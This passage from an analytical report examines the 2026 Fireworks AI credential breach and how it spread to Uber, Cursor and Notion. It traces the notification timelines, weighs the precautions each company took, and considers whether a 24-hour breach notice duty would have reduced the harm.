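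On balance, the criticism justifies short reports and restricted circulation, but not waiting for a fix. A fix for prompt injection might never come, and customers who knew of the flaw could protect themselves in the meantime. For the same reason, a national team that delays circulation should set a date to review the delay, perhaps after two weeks. It should forward the report once the manufacturer has blocked the known route of attack, even if the underlying problem remains.

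A manufacturer that wants to limit who sees its report should ask for this when it files and explain why wider circulation would be dangerous. It can indicate in the notification how sensitive the information is, and the national team takes this into account. Without such a request, the team may forward the report within hours to every country where the product is available.

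## The Fireworks AI breach of 2026, tested against the duties

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. In October 2026, intruders used its internal credentials to reach customers' keys and data. Press reports and the companies' notices link the breach to losses at Uber, Notion and Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents. According to the details made public so far, the intruders used stolen keys and passwords and did not need to trick a model.

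### Two events and a series of notices

On 6 October, Fireworks AI found that someone was misusing its credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, in a limited number of customer accounts. Those settings included keys that customers had stored as secrets. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), Fireworks AI published its first bulletin on 9 October, when it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or training data.

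The second event began on 23 October with an attack on a cloud company that hosted Fireworks AI's research machines. The next day, the intruder used that company to reach Fireworks AI's development machines and ran an unauthorised program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks AI detected this the same day.

On 9 November Fireworks AI published a much wider account, which Greig (2026) summarises in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The intruder had taken billing information and, for some customers, secrets and datasets. David adds that the intruder also took incomplete model weights. Fireworks AI has not explained how the intruder first obtained its credentials.

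| Date (2026) | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks AI finds misuse of its credentials | |
| 7 October | Intruder reaches Uber's data | 1 day after the discovery |
| 9 October | Uber's supplier tells it about the stolen credentials | 3 days after the discovery |
| 13 October | Uber establishes that the data include personal information | 4 days after the supplier's notice |
| 24 October | Second event at Fireworks AI | 18 days after the first discovery |
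| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a tampered extension | 5 days after the second event |
| 2 November | Fireworks AI tells Notion | 27 days after the first discovery, 9 after the second event |
| 9 November | Notion tells its affected customers | 7 days after it first heard |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with US states | 32 days after its supplier told it |

The dates suggest one intruder moving from company to company, but the public record does not confirm that a single intrusion caused all three losses. The second event cannot have caused the access to Uber's data on 7 October. Cursor has not published when the attacker copied its data. Notion has not said which event exposed its customers' chats, so the delay in telling Notion was either 27 days or 9.

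Even the evidence linking Uber to Fireworks AI comes partly from the press. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) reports that Uber's notice did not name the supplier and that TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks AI. The dates are consistent with this, and in July Fireworks (2026) had named Uber as a customer that trains and runs custom models on its platform.

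Fireworks AI blames a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. Greig quotes Google's investigators, who have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day at some victims. A group like this looks for keys to models but can also use any other keys it finds.

### Fireworks AI: keys that still worked a day later

Fireworks AI controlled the credentials, its store of customers' secrets, and the separation between its research machines and customers' data. The most useful precaution would have been to cancel every credential the intruder might hold as soon as Fireworks AI found the misuse. It began containing the intrusion on 6 October, but someone used stolen credentials to reach Uber's data on 7 October. Fireworks AI may not have known by then which credentials the intruder had. The companies have not published the times, so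 the gap between the two events could be anything from minutes to nearly two days.

The question in the second event is why an intruder on a development machine could access customer data. Fireworks AI has since isolated affected systems, removed unnecessary privileges and moved some training jobs to a separate environment. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. These changes show that stricter separation was feasible, though they don't prove that the earlier security was inadequate.

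Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the state laws on frontier AI would normally cover Fireworks AI's hosting. Its duties came mainly from other US state laws and its contracts, plus the GDPR where that applies. None of the three customers has published its contract with Fireworks AI, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met its notice periods.

### Uber: alerts that did not fire

The latest count for Uber is 149,346 people affected in the United States. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées*, traces this figure to a filing in Texas on 13 November. EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) shows that a lower figure in circulation, 7,870, covers only three states.

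The intruder opened images of driving licences and extracted names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber had created the cloud storage for its supplier's work, as CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) explains. Uber's cloud security team managed the storage, according to Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*. Uber's systems raised no alert because the intruder logged in with the supplier's valid credentials.

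The supplier and Uber therefore shared responsibility for the weak point. The supplier lost the credentials, but Uber decided what they could access and how closely to monitor their use. One of Uber's precautions worked, since the credentials did not give access to its other systems.

An alert that looks for failed logins or unknown accounts cannot catch an intruder with a valid key. Uber needed alerts on what the account did after logging in. Two measures from the clinic's security programme would have suited this storage:

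- **Restricting the key to the supplier's network addresses.** This would have stopped an intruder who used the key from elsewhere, but not one working from inside the supplier's systems.
- **Adding a decoy file.** Uber could have stored an invented licence that the supplier's software had instructions to skip. Anyone who copied the whole folder would have opened it and set off an alert.

An alert on data volume might have been less reliable. If the supplier normally read thousands of images at a time, a mass download would have looked ordinary.

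Storing fewer images would have limited the loss even if every alert failed. Uber has not publicly explained why the supplier needed the images, so it is hard to judge whether a smaller sample or images with the numbers blacked out would have been enough.

The supplier told Uber within three days. That is slower than the 24 hours suggested earlier, but the law may not have required any notice. California's statute applies to a company that holds the data, and Uber held the licences while the supplier held only the keys to them. A contract clause requiring notice of stolen keys would close this gap.

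Most of the delay for drivers came afterwards. Uber knew by 13 October that the data included personal information, and its notice is dated 10 November, four weeks later. Uber probably needed some of that time to identify people from the images and find out where they lived. Whether the delay was lawful depends on each state's deadline and on whether that deadline runs from 9 or 13 October.

Drivers could have acted on an earlier warning, even an incomplete one. They cannot change their date of birth like a password, but they can freeze their credit to stop anyone opening accounts in their name. Uber took 34 days to notify a driver whose licence the intruder copied on 7 October. It could have sent a short message through its app in mid-October and followed up with letters. Uber has offered drivers free credit monitoring, and had found no misuse of the data when it wrote to them.

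### Cursor: passwords in the agents' records

Cursor gives the fullest account of how one stolen key led to further losses. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attack goes through four steps:

1. **The supplier's key.** Cursor had given Fireworks AI a key to a read-only store of agent traces, which are records of what its coding agents did. The attacker obtained the key and copied data from the store.
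2. **Credentials in the traces.** A few traces contained credentials that Cursor had not removed. The attacker used them to enter online tools that Cursor's staff used.
3. **More credentials.** Those tools gave access to archived source code, customer support emails and other credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. **The tampered extension.** On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that serves Cursor's marketplace. They stayed there for about 11 hours.

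At most 5,000 users may have received the altered extension, which tried to give the attacker a way to log in to the user's computer. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, this failed on most computers because of mistakes in the malicious code and a lack of administrator rights. The extension still added the attacker's key and sent out details of the computer. It also left behind other programs that kept running after a user removed the extension.

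At the start of the attack, fewer than 0.05% of users had traces in the stolen data, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. A company that judged the severity by the number of records stolen would have badly underestimated it, because one working credential can give access to thousands more records.

Coding agents are particularly likely to collect credentials because they read a project's files and run commands. They will come across passwords in configuration files, and their traces may record them. The traces in this case came from sessions that Cursor's terms allowed it to use for training, but permission to train on data doesn't make the data safe to share. A read-only key still lets its holder copy everything the key gives access to.

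Cursor controlled the contents of the store, so it was in the best position to prevent the later steps. It could have scanned the traces for credentials before saving them, and again before giving Fireworks AI access. Most of the traces dated from 2025. If the credentials in them had expired after 90 days, most would probably have been useless by October 2026. Cursor could also have deleted the traces once the training that needed them had finished.

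Since the attack, Cursor has expanded its scanning for credentials and, where its suppliers allow, restricted the locations from which keys work. It has also moved its inference away from Fireworks AI and replaced all the credentials in its internal systems.

It is not public when Fireworks AI told Cursor about the breach. Cursor credits its own monitoring with finding the attacker's activity. Its 13 November update describes two weeks of investigation, which suggests that the investigation began at the end of October. This doesn't establish that Fireworks AI failed to warn Cursor or warned it too late.

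Cursor warned its users quickly. Its first notice, dated 29 October, gave them a command to check their computers and a script to remove the malicious files. It listed only version 2.1.313 of the extension as malicious, but the November update also lists 2.1.312. A user with 2.1.312 could have read the first notice and wrongly concluded they had nothing to do.

The tampered extension is also the part of the case that fits the Cyber Resilience Act best. Cursor's editor is an installed product, and an event that can put malicious code on users' computers can be a severe incident under the Act. If Cursor sells the editor in the EU, it probably had to send an early warning within 24 hours. The earlier theft of a key from its host did not clearly trigger the same duty.

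### Notion: a first warning about test data

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) sets out what the company knew on each day. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks AI told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be invented test data. Notion still disconnected its systems from Fireworks AI by the next morning, and deleted all its data there on 4 November. Fireworks AI did not warn until 6 November that the intruders might have reached customers' data. It confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, and Notion contacted affected customers the next day.

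The data included chats with Notion's AI from fewer than 1% of workspaces. Notion had used Fireworks AI to sort these chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the chats had no label identifying their author or workspace.

Removing the labels was a sensible precaution that reduced the harm. It did not protect any names or passwords in the text itself, so Notion advised affected customers to treat the chats as exposed and replace any credentials they had pasted into them.

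Notion decided how much chat text to send and when to delete it. Fireworks AI has no evidence that anyone took prompts or responses from its inference service, but the chats were in a dataset that the intruders reached. Uber's licence images and Cursor's traces were also stored files, so a promise of zero data retention for live requests would not have protected any of this data. A customer therefore needs a list of every file its host stores or can open, including files on the customer's own servers.

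Notion was right to disconnect before it knew customer data was involved. Deleting the data so soon was riskier, because the investigation might have needed it. Fireworks AI could still supply the affected dataset four days later, so the deletion seems to have done no harm.

Where the GDPR applies to the chats, Fireworks AI had to tell Notion without undue delay, and Notion then had to tell the businesses that use its product without undue delay. Notion told them three days after hearing that customers' data might be involved, and one day after receiving the final dataset. These businesses would in principle have become aware on 9 November, so those that had to report to an authority could have done so as late as 12 November. That is 19 days after the second event, even if every company after Fireworks AI met its deadline.

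### Three other notices

Other suppliers have handled similar decisions differently.

| Supplier | Found the intrusion | Notice | Knew the full extent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | 9 November 2025 | Told OpenAI it was investigating, on an unpublished date; sent the affected data on 25 November | Largely, by the time OpenAI told its users |
| Hugging Face | In the week of 16 July 2026 | Public notice on 16 July | No |
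| Braintrust | 4 May 2026 | Email to customers on 5 May | Probably not |

Mixpanel supplied OpenAI with web analytics. OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) on 26 November, 17 days after Mixpanel found the intrusion but only one day after OpenAI received the affected data. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations.

Because OpenAI waited for the data, it could tell users precisely that the attacker had not taken passwords or API keys and that they did not need to replace any. But during those 17 days, before users knew to be suspicious, a thief could have used the names and email addresses to send convincing fraudulent messages. The notice was also still incomplete. In December OpenAI clarified that the incident had affected some ChatGPT users too, although it had contacted them directly at the same time as the others.

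Hugging Face published its notice before it knew whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described what the company had found and recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity. Hugging Face did not yet know that the intruder came from OpenAI's test environment, which OpenAI announced the following week (Fortune, 2026). The notice was still useful, because users could replace their tokens without knowing who the intruder was.

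The intrusion at Braintrust is the closest comparison with the first event at Fireworks AI. Braintrust runs a platform for testing and monitoring AI, and it stored the keys customers use to reach AI models. SecurityWeek reported that Braintrust found the intrusion on 4 May and emailed customers the next day, with signs of the attack to look for and steps to take. This shows that a supplier can send a useful notice within about a day of discovering an intrusion, though one example can't show that every host could do the same.

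### What a 24-hour notice could have changed

If Fireworks AI had been required to warn all its customers within 24 hours of each discovery, the first warning would have been due on 7 October and the second on 25 October.

It did publish a bulletin on 9 October, but customers had to find it and decide whether it applied to them. The bulletin concerned secrets in evaluation jobs, so a customer that had never run such a job could reasonably have read it and done nothing. The first warning would have helped Uber or Cursor only if it had included an instruction to replace every key customers had given Fireworks AI, including keys to storage on their own systems.

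| Customer | What the warning could have changed | What it could not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Might have prevented the theft if it arrived before the intruder on 7 October; otherwise Uber could have cut off access up to two days sooner | The loss of images already copied, and the 32 days before Uber filed its notices |
| Cursor | 22 days to replace keys before the tampered extension appeared, or 4 days after the second warning | The credentials already in the traces, unless Cursor thought to look for them |
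| Notion | Disconnection about 26 days sooner, or 8 days sooner after the second warning | The loss of chats already copied |

The Notion figures are based on the assumption that Notion would have reacted as fast as it did in November. If the second event exposed the chats, the October warning could have prevented the whole loss, because Notion would have deleted its data two weeks before the intruder arrived. If the first event exposed them, the warning would have helped mainly by letting customers replace any passwords in the chats sooner.

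Cancelling the key would have been enough for Cursor only if the attacker had not yet copied the traces. Once the traces were copied, Cursor also had to find and cancel the credentials in them. A warning that listed the data stores each stolen key could open might have prompted Cursor to check what those stores contained.

Because the breach affected a limited number of accounts, a warning to all 10,000 customers would have led most of them to replace their keys unnecessarily. If this took each customer an hour, the total would be 10,000 hours. If each of Uber's 149,346 drivers spent half an hour freezing their credit, the total would be about 75,000 hours. With these invented times, the warning would be worth sending if it had more than about a 13% chance of preventing the theft from Uber alone. A large customer would need much longer than an hour, which raises that threshold, but counting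 identity theft and the losses at Cursor and Notion would lower it.

The case for passing a vague warning on to everyone is weaker. More than 99% of Notion's workspaces were unaffected, and on the evening of 2 November Notion knew only about test data. Messaging every customer then would have caused a lot of worry and given most of them nothing to do. By 6 November, Notion had a reason to warn customers who used Insights. Instead of waiting for the final dataset, it could have asked them to replace any passwords they had pasted into a chat, which would have given them up to three extra days.
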